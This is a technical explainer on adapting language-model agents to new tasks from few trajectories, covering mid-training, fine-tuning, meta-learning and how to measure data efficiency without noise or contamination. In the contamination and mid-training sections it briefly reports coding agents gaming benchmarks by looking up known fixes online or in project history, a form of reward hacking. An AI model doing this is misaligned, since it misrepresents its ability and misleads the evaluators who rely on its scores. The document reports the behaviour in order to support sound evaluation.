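# Transfer learning and meta-learning for language-model agents: adapting to new tasks from limited interaction data

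## What it means to adapt an agent from limited interaction data

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in software over many steps, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Such agents fix bugs in code repositories, run commands in a terminal and fill in forms on websites. They tend to do worse in unfamiliar software. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2025), a survey of the field, lists poor generalisation to unfamiliar environments among the main limits of current systems.

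Adapting an agent means changing the agent, or the resources it can use, so that it does better on a particular new task. A new task rarely comes with thousands of recorded runs to learn from, and there might be only five recordings of a clerk doing the job or twenty attempts by the agent itself. The two broad approaches to this shortage are transfer learning, which trains the model widely beforehand and then adapts it by an ordinary method, and meta-learning, which trains the model to adapt to new tasks.

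### The agent loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and the model generates text from it. If the text contains a tool call, such as a shell command, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so the prompt grows at every step, and Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

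The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the program around the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of another coding agent, describes it as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context the model sees. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the same idea as an equation: agentic LLM = LLM + harness, where LLM stands for large language model.

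The second term of that sum can matter a good deal. In a comparison cited in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 tasks (2%) from the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Mobile in the open-source harness OpenCode, and six (12%) in Cursor, a commercial harness. These numbers are too small to estimate the gap precisely, but they suggest it is risky to conclude from a single harness that a model cannot do a task.

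Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes one turn of the loop in symbols. Leaving out the checking step, the core of it is

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ (such as a web page or an error message), $m_t$ is whatever the harness has fetched from stored memory, and $a_t$ is the action. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, which assigns a probability to each possible action given the inputs to the right of the bar. In a harness like Codex's, those inputs also include the record of all earlier steps. The harness validates the proposed action and executes it, which changes the environment and may add to the memory.

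### One run and its record

Suppose a retailer has an agent that handles refunds in its internal ticket system, and a customer has paid twice for a $48 order. The agent opens the ticket, reads the complaint, searches for the order number and finds two identical charges. It submits the refund form, but the system rejects it because the reason code is missing. The agent opens the list of codes, picks the one for duplicate charges and submits the form again. The system returns a reference number and the status "awaiting approval". The agent then closes the ticket and reports that the job is done.

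Unfortunately, in this company closing a ticket cancels any refund that still awaits approval. The customer gets nothing.

The full record of this run is called a trajectory. It contains the observations, the model's reasoning, the actions with their exact arguments, and the outcome. One attempt, from the start to success, failure or time-out, is an episode, often called a rollout in the research literature. If a clerk who knew the rule or a stronger model had handled the ticket, the record would be a demonstration, which is a trajectory for the agent to learn from.

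The agent lacked two pieces of local knowledge, the reason code and the rule about closing tickets. It got the reason code from the error message within one step, and any competent agent can recover from that kind of gap without help. Nothing on the screen revealed the rule, and the agent has to learn knowledge like this from interaction data. A single good demonstration might contain the rule without making it obvious, because the clerk leaves the ticket open and moves on.

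### Why interaction data is scarce

Agent runs are long. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a training corpus at NVIDIA of over a million trajectories, with about 39 billion tokens (word fragments) and 30 million tool calls, or roughly 39,000 tokens and 30 tool calls per run. Twenty demonstrations of that length would contain about 780,000 tokens, but only twenty examples of the job going from beginning to end.

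Someone also has to build an environment for the agent to practise in. An agent cannot try out refunds on real customers, so the retailer needs a copy of its ticket system, filled with invented orders and reset before each attempt so that earlier refunds don't carry over. It also needs a grader, either code or another model, to decide whether an attempt succeeded. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in this trade for the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, report prices of around $20,000 for a simple website replica and about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack. Individual tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. A single replica may support hundreds of tasks, which spreads the cost for an AI lab but is little help to a firm with one workflow. One lab researcher told them that many of the cheap replicas are too buggy to be useful. Some groups now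 use language models to simulate the software's responses instead, which *EnvACE* (2026) attributes to the expense of building and scaling real environments.

Feedback also comes late. The refund agent's grader can check the ledger only once the run is over, and it returns one verdict on the whole run without marking the step that went wrong. Xu lists sparse or delayed rewards, along with the expense of each run, among the main obstacles to learning by trial and error in such settings. The problem is worse when successes are rare. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, since there is nothing to compare when every attempt fails. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time has about a two in three chance of failing all of its first twenty attempts.

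Lastly, the systems that most need adaptation are private. Public text contains plenty of code and manuals, but Singhal and colleagues note that pre-training corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions. No public corpus has the retailer's ticket rules. AI developers have begun to pay for such material. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), Google bought the bankrupt Spirit Airlines' data, including 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, for $10 million. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes brokers offering companies one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for documents, emails, Slack messages and tickets. Both articles are second-hand summaries, and the brokers' figures come from sales pitches, but buyers would have little reason to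 pay these sums for data already on the open web.

The benefit of the purchases is less clear. MIT Technology Review found that no company had released a test comparing training on real-world records with the alternatives. A ticket archive contains what people wrote to each other but mostly omits the searches, clicks and rejected forms in between, so a developer must turn it into a practice environment before it yields trajectories. An archive bought from another firm also lacks the rules of the firm where the agent will work.

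### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of general text and code. Singhal and colleagues report that developers usually pre-train on sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so an average agent trajectory would not fit into one.

Mid-training is the phase between pre-training and whatever follows. The working definition in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) is any intermediate phase whose data is smaller and more specialised than the general corpus but larger than the final target dataset. Singhal and colleagues trained on stretches of up to 256,000 tokens, enough to fit whole repositories and long trajectories. Agent trajectories made up a tenth of their mixture. Most of the rest was ordinary software-engineering material, such as code repositories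 and proposed code changes, and a fifth was replayed from pre-training so that the model would not lose its general abilities.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) updates the weights so that the model reproduces the actions in given trajectories. Writing $h_t$ for everything in the prompt at step $t$, it minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

which falls as the model assigns higher probability to the action the demonstrator took. With the clerk's demonstration, the update makes "leave the ticket open" more likely at the point where the clerk left it open. The sum runs over the agent's own actions only. The software's replies stay in the prompt as context, and Singhal and colleagues found that training the model to predict those replies during mid-training made results worse after SFT.

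Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own attempts. The model tries a task several times, the grader scores each try, and the update makes what the model did in the better-scoring tries more likely. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen et al., 2026) describes the tradeoff between SFT and RL. SFT on a stronger model's trajectories is simple to run, but the student rarely becomes much better than its teacher. RL doesn't have this limit, but a model that starts out weak mostly fails and improves slowly or not at all.

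Developers use SFT and RL to finish a general-purpose model, and a practitioner can use them again, on a much smaller scale, to fit that model to a new task. Singhal and colleagues used 100 billion tokens in their full SFT stage, more than a hundred thousand times as many as twenty average trajectories contain. Because adaptation adds so little data, the result depends mostly on the prior, which is the model before adaptation. A prior is judged by how quickly it adapts.

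At this smaller scale practitioners often avoid touching the full set of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains a small add-on, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Jiang and colleagues state that LoRA typically matches the quality of full fine-tuning while updating less than 1% of parameters, but their claim is about fine-tuning in general, not about very small sets of trajectories. LoRA saves memory and storage, since a firm can keep one shared model and a small add-on per workflow, but it does not by itself give the model any information missing from the trajectories.

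### How transfer learning and meta-learning use the same tasks

*Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of learning to learn to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1987. It distinguishes transfer learning, where the prior comes from ordinary training on earlier tasks, from meta-learning, where an outer optimisation evaluates how much the prior helps the model learn a new task and improves the prior on that basis.

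Take a developer with 100 office tasks, several trajectories for each, and a 101st task still to come:

```
TRANSFER LEARNING
100 tasks  ->  pool all the trajectories
           ->  train the model to do the tasks
           ->  starting model
Task 101   ->  a few trajectories
           ->  ordinary fine-tuning or prompting  ->  adapted agent

META-LEARNING
100 tasks  ->  keep the tasks apart; split each one into
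               a part to learn from and a part to score
   inner loop:  adapt to one task, using its first part
   outer loop:  score the adapted agent on the second part, then
                change the starting model so that agents adapted
                from it score higher; repeat across the tasks
           ->  starting model
Task 101   ->  a few trajectories
           ->  the same inner loop  ->  adapted agent
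```

In symbols, with $D_i$ for the data of task $i$ and $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the error on it, broad training for transfer minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} \mathcal{L}_i(\theta;\, D_i)$$

and meta-learning minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} \mathcal{L}_i\big(U(\theta, D_i^{\text{learn}});\; D_i^{\text{score}}\big)$$

where $U$ is the inner loop: it takes the starting model and a little data and returns an adapted agent. The whole difference is the $U$. Transfer learning measures error before any adaptation, meta-learning after it.

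If the 100 tasks come from companies with different rules about closing tickets, a model can do well under the transfer objective by memorising each company's rule. Nothing in training pushes it to work out an unknown rule from three examples, though it may learn to do so anyway. The meta-learning objective rewards this skill directly, because the model scores well on the second part by working out the rule from the first.

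*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) identifies a diverse distribution of training tasks, rather than a dataset for one task, as the defining requirement of meta-learning. The training tasks also have to resemble the new tasks. Hospedales and colleagues use the term meta-overfitting for cases where a model learns how to learn the training tasks but the skill does not carry over to new ones. They describe it as relatively common, especially when there are few training tasks.

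The inner loop, which adapts an agent to a new task, can work without updating the agent's weights. MAML learns starting weights that need only a few steps of fine-tuning for each new task. In meta-RL for language agents, the weights instead stay fixed during adaptation, and training rewards success over several attempts that the model can look back on.

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, point out that transfer learning and meta-learning become harder to tell apart once developers pre-train a large model on many tasks and then test how fast it adapts. Large language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt even when no one explicitly trained them to do so. The criterion of Hospedales and colleagues settles most cases. If training did not optimise how well the model performs after adaptation, the method is transfer learning,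 however quickly the resulting model learns.

### Where the adaptation is stored

Whatever the method, the retailer's rule about closing tickets has to end up somewhere, and there are three places for it.

Changing the prompt takes the least effort. A developer writes the rule into the instructions or pastes in the clerk's demonstration, and the model behaves differently with its weights unchanged. This is called in-context adaptation, and it lasts only while that text stays in the context. In Claude Code, for instance, each new session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a long conversation can get lost when the harness summarises the conversation to free up space.

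SFT and RL adapt an agent by updating all its weights or training a LoRA add-on. The change persists across sessions and takes up no room in the prompt. But nobody can read the learned rule in the weights or correct it with a text editor when the company changes its policy, and Jiang and colleagues warn that training on a new task can make the model forget old ones. Both methods also require access to the weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning.

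The remaining place to store what an agent learns is a set of notes outside the model, which the harness keeps between runs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes persistent memory, project-level context and reusable skills as parts of the harness. Claude Code has all three. For memory, the model saves its own notes, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes (whichever comes first) load at the start of each session. For project-level context, users write standing instructions in CLAUDE.md. Skills are instructions for a particular kind of job, and only a short description of each loads until the model needs the full text.

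Notes outlast the session, and people can read and edit them, but they affect behaviour only when the harness puts them back into the prompt. In the agent loop's notation, $m_t$ comes from the note store. A refund agent with the right rule on file can therefore still fail, either because the harness does not load the note or because the model reads it and closes the ticket anyway.

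## Designing a test that measures data efficiency

Suppose a vendor tells the retailer that its agent can learn a new ticket system from five demonstrations. If the retailer supplied five demonstrations and counted the agent's successes on twenty other tickets, the result would be hard to interpret. The agent might have done as well with no demonstrations, the twenty tickets might closely resemble the five demonstrated ones, and with so few tickets, luck alone can easily move the score by ten percentage points.

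Data efficiency is the performance an agent gains on a new task per unit of data used to learn it, such as a trajectory, an episode or a token. A tester first has to decide what counts as a new task.

### Fixing what is new

The refund agent may have used this ticket system before but never issued a refund. It may have used other ticket systems but not this one, or it may never have done customer service. It may also have done the job many times, but in a different harness. Each case tests a different kind of transfer, and a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the others.

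The web benchmark *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) separates the first three. It contains 2,350 tasks that paid workers demonstrated on 137 real websites, with three held-out test sets of increasing novelty. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) later matched the pages to screenshots and released a smaller, cleaned version. The right-hand column below gives the cleaned counts as listed in *AdaptAgent* (Verma, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), a study of web agents that learn from one or two demonstrations.

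| Test set | What is new to the agent | Tasks, 2023 | Tasks, cleaned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | The task, on a familiar website | 252 | 174 |
| Cross-website | The website, in a familiar domain such as travel | 177 | 142 |
| Cross-domain | The whole domain (information or service sites) | 912 | 694 |

Zheng and colleagues themselves list 177 cross-task tasks, so papers on this benchmark differ slightly even when they use the same release.

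More novelty does not always mean a lower score. The largest model that Deng and colleagues fine-tuned got 52.0% of steps right on familiar websites and 38.9% on new websites, but did no worse on new domains, at 39.6%. All three test sets use the same harness, so measuring transfer to a new harness requires running the same tasks in a second one.

Mind2Web's standard scoring compares each action with the one a worker recorded on a saved copy of the page, so it counts a different but valid route as an error. Zheng and colleagues found that scores on live websites differed noticeably from those on saved pages for this reason, and they considered the live scores more informative. The problem could be worse in an adaptation test, because a demonstration may raise the score on saved pages partly by showing which of several valid routes the workers preferred.

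Test tasks can also be less new than their label suggests. Verma and colleagues found that the cross-task set overlapped substantially with the training set. One training task asked for the cheapest flight from London to New York in May, and a test task asked for the cheapest from New York to Toronto in April. They measured the resemblance with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined:

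$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"Add Prometheus movie to watchlist" and "add The Wire to the watchlist" share three words out of seven, so their similarity is about 0.43.

To repair the split, they pooled the training and cross-task tasks and measured the word overlap between every pair from the same website. The tasks least similar to their closest match became the new test set, and the rest became training data, with both sets keeping their original sizes. Word overlap misses pairs that describe the same job in different words. Choosing the most unusual tasks on each site may also make the test harder, so scores on the repaired split are not directly comparable with older ones.

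### The adaptation set and the learning curve

The adaptation set is the few demonstrations or episodes that the agent may learn from, and its tasks must not count towards the score. Verma and colleagues drew two adaptation tasks from each of the ten new websites and scored the agent on the remaining 122 of the 142 tasks. For a new domain, they excluded from scoring the entire website that supplied the demonstrations. They averaged the results over five different draws because the result can depend on which demonstrations the agent gets.

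The unadapted agent has to run on the same remaining tasks as the adapted agent. A practitioner who tries four learning rates and keeps the one that scores best on the test tasks has used those tasks as adaptation data.

The tester then adapts the agent with several amounts of data and plots success against the amount to get a learning curve. A logarithmic horizontal axis suits small amounts of data because it gives each doubling the same width, and going from one demonstration to two may matter as much as going from fifty to a hundred. Zero can't be shown on a logarithmic axis, so the tester draws the unadapted agent's score as a horizontal line.

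Here are invented results for two agents:

| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30% | 34% | 37% | 39% | 40% | 41% |
| Agent B | 15% | 27% | 35% | 41% | 45% | 47% |

Agent A scores higher than agent B after one demonstration, but B scores higher after eight. To reach 41%, B needs four demonstrations and A needs sixteen, so B is four times as data-efficient at that level. A firm that can collect only one demonstration should still choose A. A claim of data efficiency therefore needs a stated budget or a stated target, because a single point on the curve doesn't show which agent is more data-efficient in general.

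*Kimi-Dev* (2025) uses this design to compare four versions of a 72-billion-parameter model, saved after successive stages of training. Each version went through SFT on several amounts of agent data, and the version from the last stage did best in nearly every setting.

Singhal and colleagues compared starting models by giving each one an identical SFT run. They also tracked several measures that require no adaptation and so take less compute, including how well a model predicted unseen code and how well it kept track of a file through a long series of edits. These measures improved with mid-training but did not follow the results after SFT closely enough to guide decisions.

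Shen and colleagues found that their learning curves for coding agents followed a power law with an average prediction error of 0.4 points. They suggest using the fitted curve as a check, since a result far from it is more likely to be noise than a breakthrough. But their curves cover thousands of trajectories and may not describe performance between one and sixteen demonstrations.

### Controls

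A rising curve shows that the data helped, but not that the adaptation method deserves the credit. Four comparisons help to settle that:

- Put the same demonstrations in the prompt of the unadapted model. If this works as well, changing the weights has mainly saved prompt space. For long trajectories the control runs out early, because the prompt can hold only so many.
- Fine-tune an ordinary starting model on the same demonstrations. A meta-learned model has to beat this result, since any model might improve after seeing examples from the new site.
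- Match the total amount of training data. Verma and colleagues meta-trained on 292 tasks and trained a conventional baseline on the same 292, alongside another that used all 1,009.
- Report the data spent before the new task arrived. An agent that needs two demonstrations after 500 billion tokens of mid-training is cheap to adapt but was expensive to prepare.

The second control is to give the baselines the same demonstrations as the meta-learned model. In *AdaptAgent*, the meta-learned model received two demonstrations from each new website, while the conventionally trained baselines received none, so its advantage over them combines the effects of meta-learning and the extra examples.

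How much the resources used in earlier training matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. A firm choosing between two finished models can ignore them, apart from their effect on the price. But a researcher claiming that one training method is more efficient than another has to account for them, because the apparent efficiency may come from using more resources in training.

### Independent tries and tries with feedback

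Many evaluations give the agent several attempts and report pass@k, the share of tasks it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, estimate it from $m$ runs on each of $N$ tasks, where $c_i$ is the number of successes on task $i$:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\binom{m-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}\right]$$

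The fraction is the chance that $k$ runs picked at random from the $m$ all fail. If an agent solved a task in three of ten runs, 21 of the 252 ways to pick five runs contain only failures, so the task contributes $1 - 21/252$, or about 0.92. A related measure, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed.

In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, solved 34.4% of tasks at the first attempt. It solved 52.9% in at least one of five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, pass@5 would have been about 88%. The shortfall shows that there are many tasks the model almost never solves, however often it tries.

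Pass@k involves no learning, because each attempt starts afresh. It also assumes that someone can reset the environment and recognise the successful attempt. If the agent sees its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, a later success may reflect adaptation, but it may also come from simply trying again. The evidence for adaptation is therefore the gain over the same number of independent attempts.

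The gain from feedback varies widely. *Seq@K* (2026) compares the two procedures at equal cost. On one benchmark of 28 tasks, independent attempts solved at most about 14%, while attempts with feedback reached 50% with Claude Opus 4.7 and five tries. But *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports the opposite for small code models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Starting over gave the best pass rate for the two smaller models and statistically matched the best method for the largest. Real error messages did no better than a placebo, and showing the two smaller models their own failed programs lowered success by 6 to 7 points. The two studies differ in model strength, tasks and type of feedback, so it's unclear which difference explains the conflict.

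Placebo controls are useful in any test of learning from feedback. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), on agents that write programs to grasp and lift objects, uses several. One repeats the retry prompt with no feedback. Another gives the agent feedback from a different episode of the same task, preferably one that failed for a different reason. If the agent improves as much with the wrong feedback as with the right feedback, the information in the message did not cause the improvement.

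### How much of a difference is noise

If an agent solves a randomly drawn task with probability $p$, its measured success rate on $n$ tasks has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 2.2 points on 500 tasks and 7.5 points on 44. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so on 44 tasks an agent with a true rate of 50% could easily score anywhere from 35% to 65%. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, has 500 tasks, but only 44 come from the Sphinx repository. The scores of one of Shen and colleagues' specialised agents on Sphinx had a standard deviation of about 7 points over three seeds.

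The formula covers luck in which tasks the test contains and in how the agent happens to do on each one. Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes much of the luck in task selection. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation between runs with 60,000 coding runs on SWE-bench Verified. When they repeated an identical evaluation ten times, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model choose its most probable token every time, did not remove the variation. In one pair of such runs, the model wrote identical text for 93 tokens and then phrased its next sentence differently. This led to a different search command, and only one run fixed the bug.

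The number of runs each agent needs follows from the standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs and the gain $\delta$ the tester wants to detect. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real gain), it is roughly

$$2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1.5$ points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each agent and a 1-point gain takes about 36, the same figures Bjarnason and colleagues give. On 44 similar tasks, $\sigma$ would be about 5 points, so detecting even a 5-point gain would take around 16 runs of each agent. Extra runs make the estimate for those 44 tasks more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

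An agent's overall score can stay stable across runs while its results on individual test points change. In *AgentLens* (2026), five repeats of one coding agent gave overall scores with a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. Stronger models are not always more consistent. *EvoWeb* (2026) reports a standard deviation over three runs of 0.004 in the grade of Claude Fable 5, and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, on a scale where 0.05 separates tiers of models. Three runs give only a rough estimate of these standard deviations.

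Memory and processor limits can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same model and harness under different limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model scored 6 points higher under the most generous limits than under the strictest, partly because it could use approaches that tight limits would have cut off, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match. The adapted and unadapted agents should therefore run on the same machines with the same limits.

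The results of an adaptation test also vary with the choice of demonstrations. Testing five budgets, with five draws of demonstrations per budget and three runs per draw, takes 75 evaluations. On the 122 remaining cross-website tasks, one learning curve therefore takes 9,150 episodes, not counting controls.

### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can distort a learning curve. A model that has already seen the answers may score well with no demonstrations, which hides any gain from adaptation. A demonstration may also help the model recall a stored answer, which looks like fast learning.

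Public benchmarks are particularly exposed to leaking into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could each reproduce the original human fix or specific wording from the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved a task whose hidden tests required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and its reasoning included, from memory, the software version that had introduced the parameter.

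Developers can search their training data for benchmark material, as Singhal and colleagues did for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Outsiders usually can't, so they need tasks that did not exist when the model was trained, such as the invented games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark or the retailer's own tickets. Answers can also leak during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain found that some recent coding agents looked up known fixes online or in the project's history, and their scores fell sharply once the harness blocked both.

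A learning curve can level off early because the grader is faulty, since no amount of adaptation data can teach an agent to pass a test that rejects correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, many of which made the tests reject correct solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken. The retailer can check for this problem by having a clerk complete every test ticket and confirming that the grader accepts the result.

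## Broad training on interaction data before the new task is known

Once the retailer has a test, it needs a model to evaluate. Much of what a model can do in an unfamiliar ticket system comes from training that ended before the task was known, and developers now include a good deal of interaction data in mid-training. A firm with one workflow will not run mid-training itself (NVIDIA's longest run used 500 billion tokens), but gets the result by choosing a model already trained this way.

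Developers rarely publish how they mid-train. The fullest account is NVIDIA's October 2026 recipe, in which Singhal and colleagues list the ingredients and test several of their choices. They worked with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (30 billion parameters) and Nemotron 3.5 Super (120 billion), each of which uses only a tenth of its parameters for any one token.

### What goes into the mixture

Mid-training starts from a finished base model and continues next-token prediction on a different mixture of text. This is the mixture for Lightning:

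| Source | Share | Tokens in the 500-billion run | Average passes over the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests and linked issues | 40.8% | 205.2 billion | 0.95 |
| Whole code repositories | 20.0% | 100.7 billion | 0.97 |
| Replayed pre-training data | 20.0% | 100.7 billion | 0.05 |
| Agent trajectories | 10.0% | 50.3 billion | 1.28 |
| Other long documents | 5.0% | 25.2 billion | 0.37 |
| Edit histories | 3.0% | 15.1 billion | 0.95 |
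| Build and system logs | 1.2% | 6.1 billion | 0.95 |

The NVIDIA team collected 12.1 million merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review before merging. Each example begins with the repository's file tree and relevant code and ends with the submitted change, so the model is trained to produce the change from that context. When a pull request linked to an issue, another language model checked whether the change addressed it, and the team repaired or dropped mismatches such as partial fixes.

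Pre-training usually shows a model one code file at a time, while an agent has to use functions defined in files far from the one it is editing. The team therefore packed whole repositories into single training sequences. They kept only repositories where at least 20% of the code files import another file in the project (10% for Ruby), and placed connected files next to each other. They also trained the model on edit histories. In some examples, the model is given several files before a change and must produce the files after it. In others, it is given a file's original state and every later commit in order, and must produce the final state.

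Most of the agent trajectories were left over after the team reserved its best ones for SFT, and they included runs by older teacher models. The trajectories came from more than ten harnesses. The team filtered out runs in which the agent had found the solution in the project's history or on the internet. It limited trajectories to 10–15% of the mixture because a larger share would amount to a very long SFT stage, which can reduce what the model later gains from RL.

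### Which tokens count toward the loss

For a document with tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the model minimises

$$-\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if the developer has masked it. A masked token still serves as context for later ones. Pre-training typically masks nothing, and SFT masks everything but the agent's turns.

NVIDIA's mid-training takes an intermediate approach, masking text that the model does not need to imitate, such as commit hashes, timestamps and file-path headers. In the multi-file edits, only 51% of the tokens count toward the loss. Rewriting a file after a small change mostly means copying it, so the loss on the new version covers only the changed lines and two lines around them. In agent trajectories, NVIDIA masks everything except the agent's turns, a choice other developers disagree with.

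### Protecting what the model already knows

Developers limit forgetting with replay, which mixes pre-training text into later training. Singhal and colleagues took their replay text from the base model's last pre-training phase and saw no clear benefit from raising its share from 20% to 40%. *CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, describes the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter coding model whose mid-training used 30% replay. The team found replay essential for maintaining scores on standard tests. They also used it in the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, where about 30% of the data came from the mid-training mixture.

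Lightning's mathematics scores fell during mid-training despite replay. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is very small by the end of pre-training. Mid-training needs a larger rate to learn the new material, but a larger rate also does more damage to old abilities. The base model scored 79.7% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. After 100 billion mid-training tokens, it scored 78.8% at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 74.3% at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and 61.7% at $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

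The NVIDIA team used the highest of these rates for Lightning's main runs because it favoured gains in agent work. The coding improvements below therefore come from a setting that lowered the model's maths score by more than a fifth. The team measured this drop before SFT and did not report whether SFT reverses it. For Super, the team chose a rate of $10^{-5}$. After 65 billion tokens, Super's average scores in general knowledge, maths, code and common sense had each changed by at most 1.2 points.

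Super did temporarily lose some of its long-context ability. Its base model could handle inputs of a million tokens, but NVIDIA mid-trained it on sequences a quarter of that length. After only 25 billion tokens of mid-training, its score at a million tokens on RULER, a long-context test, fell from 79.9 to 33.0. Training on about 9 billion more tokens of long documents raised the score to 81.0. NVIDIA advises mid-training before the final long-context stage. When it did so with Lightning, the model's final RULER score at 256,000 tokens was 79.7, compared with 76.6 without mid-training.

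### What the NVIDIA tests found

A base model performs poorly as an agent until SFT teaches it the task format, so benchmark scores taken right after mid-training are unreliable. The NVIDIA team used identical SFT runs for its comparisons, in a short version of 33 billion tokens and a full version of 100 billion. Most of the SFT trajectories came from GLM-5.2, a stronger model.

In the first experiment, the team mid-trained Lightning on 100 billion tokens, once with the full mixture and once without agent trajectories. After full SFT, the model solved 59.7% of SWE-bench Verified with no mid-training, 60.5% with mid-training on natural data only, and 63.5% with mid-training on the full mixture. The 0.8-point gain from natural data is within noise, since the team warns that differences of one or two points may come from run-to-run variation. Adding the agent trajectories, which made up a tenth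 of the mixture, accounted for 3.0 points of the 3.8-point total gain.

The 3.8-point total may be an overestimate. The team later re-evaluated the same two models with five runs per task instead of three and got 61.2% without mid-training and 63.2% with it. Pooling all eight runs puts the gap at about 2.7 points. Each comparison also uses a single training run, so extra evaluation runs cannot show how much the gap would vary across training runs.

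The main experiment continued to 500 billion tokens, starting from a version of Lightning that had already been through the long-context stage. The scores after full SFT, in per cent, were:

| Mid-training tokens | 0 | 100 billion | 200 billion | 300 billion | 500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.7 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8 | 57.4 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 62.8 |
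| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 34.9 | 35.8 | 36.3 | 35.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 22.6 | 22.5 | 21.4 | 24.9 | 23.6 |

Most of the gain on Verified and Pro comes within the first 100 billion tokens, while the Multilingual score keeps rising. One possible reason is that Verified contains only Python projects, and the base model was probably already strongest in Python. The score on Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks, barely changes.

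Part of the improvement probably comes from running out of context less often. Without mid-training, 4.1% of Lightning's runs on SWE-bench Pro failed because the agent filled its 256,000-token context window. After 500 billion tokens of mid-training, only 0.6% failed this way. The avoided failures would explain the whole 3.5-point gain on that benchmark only if all of those runs had succeeded, which is unlikely.

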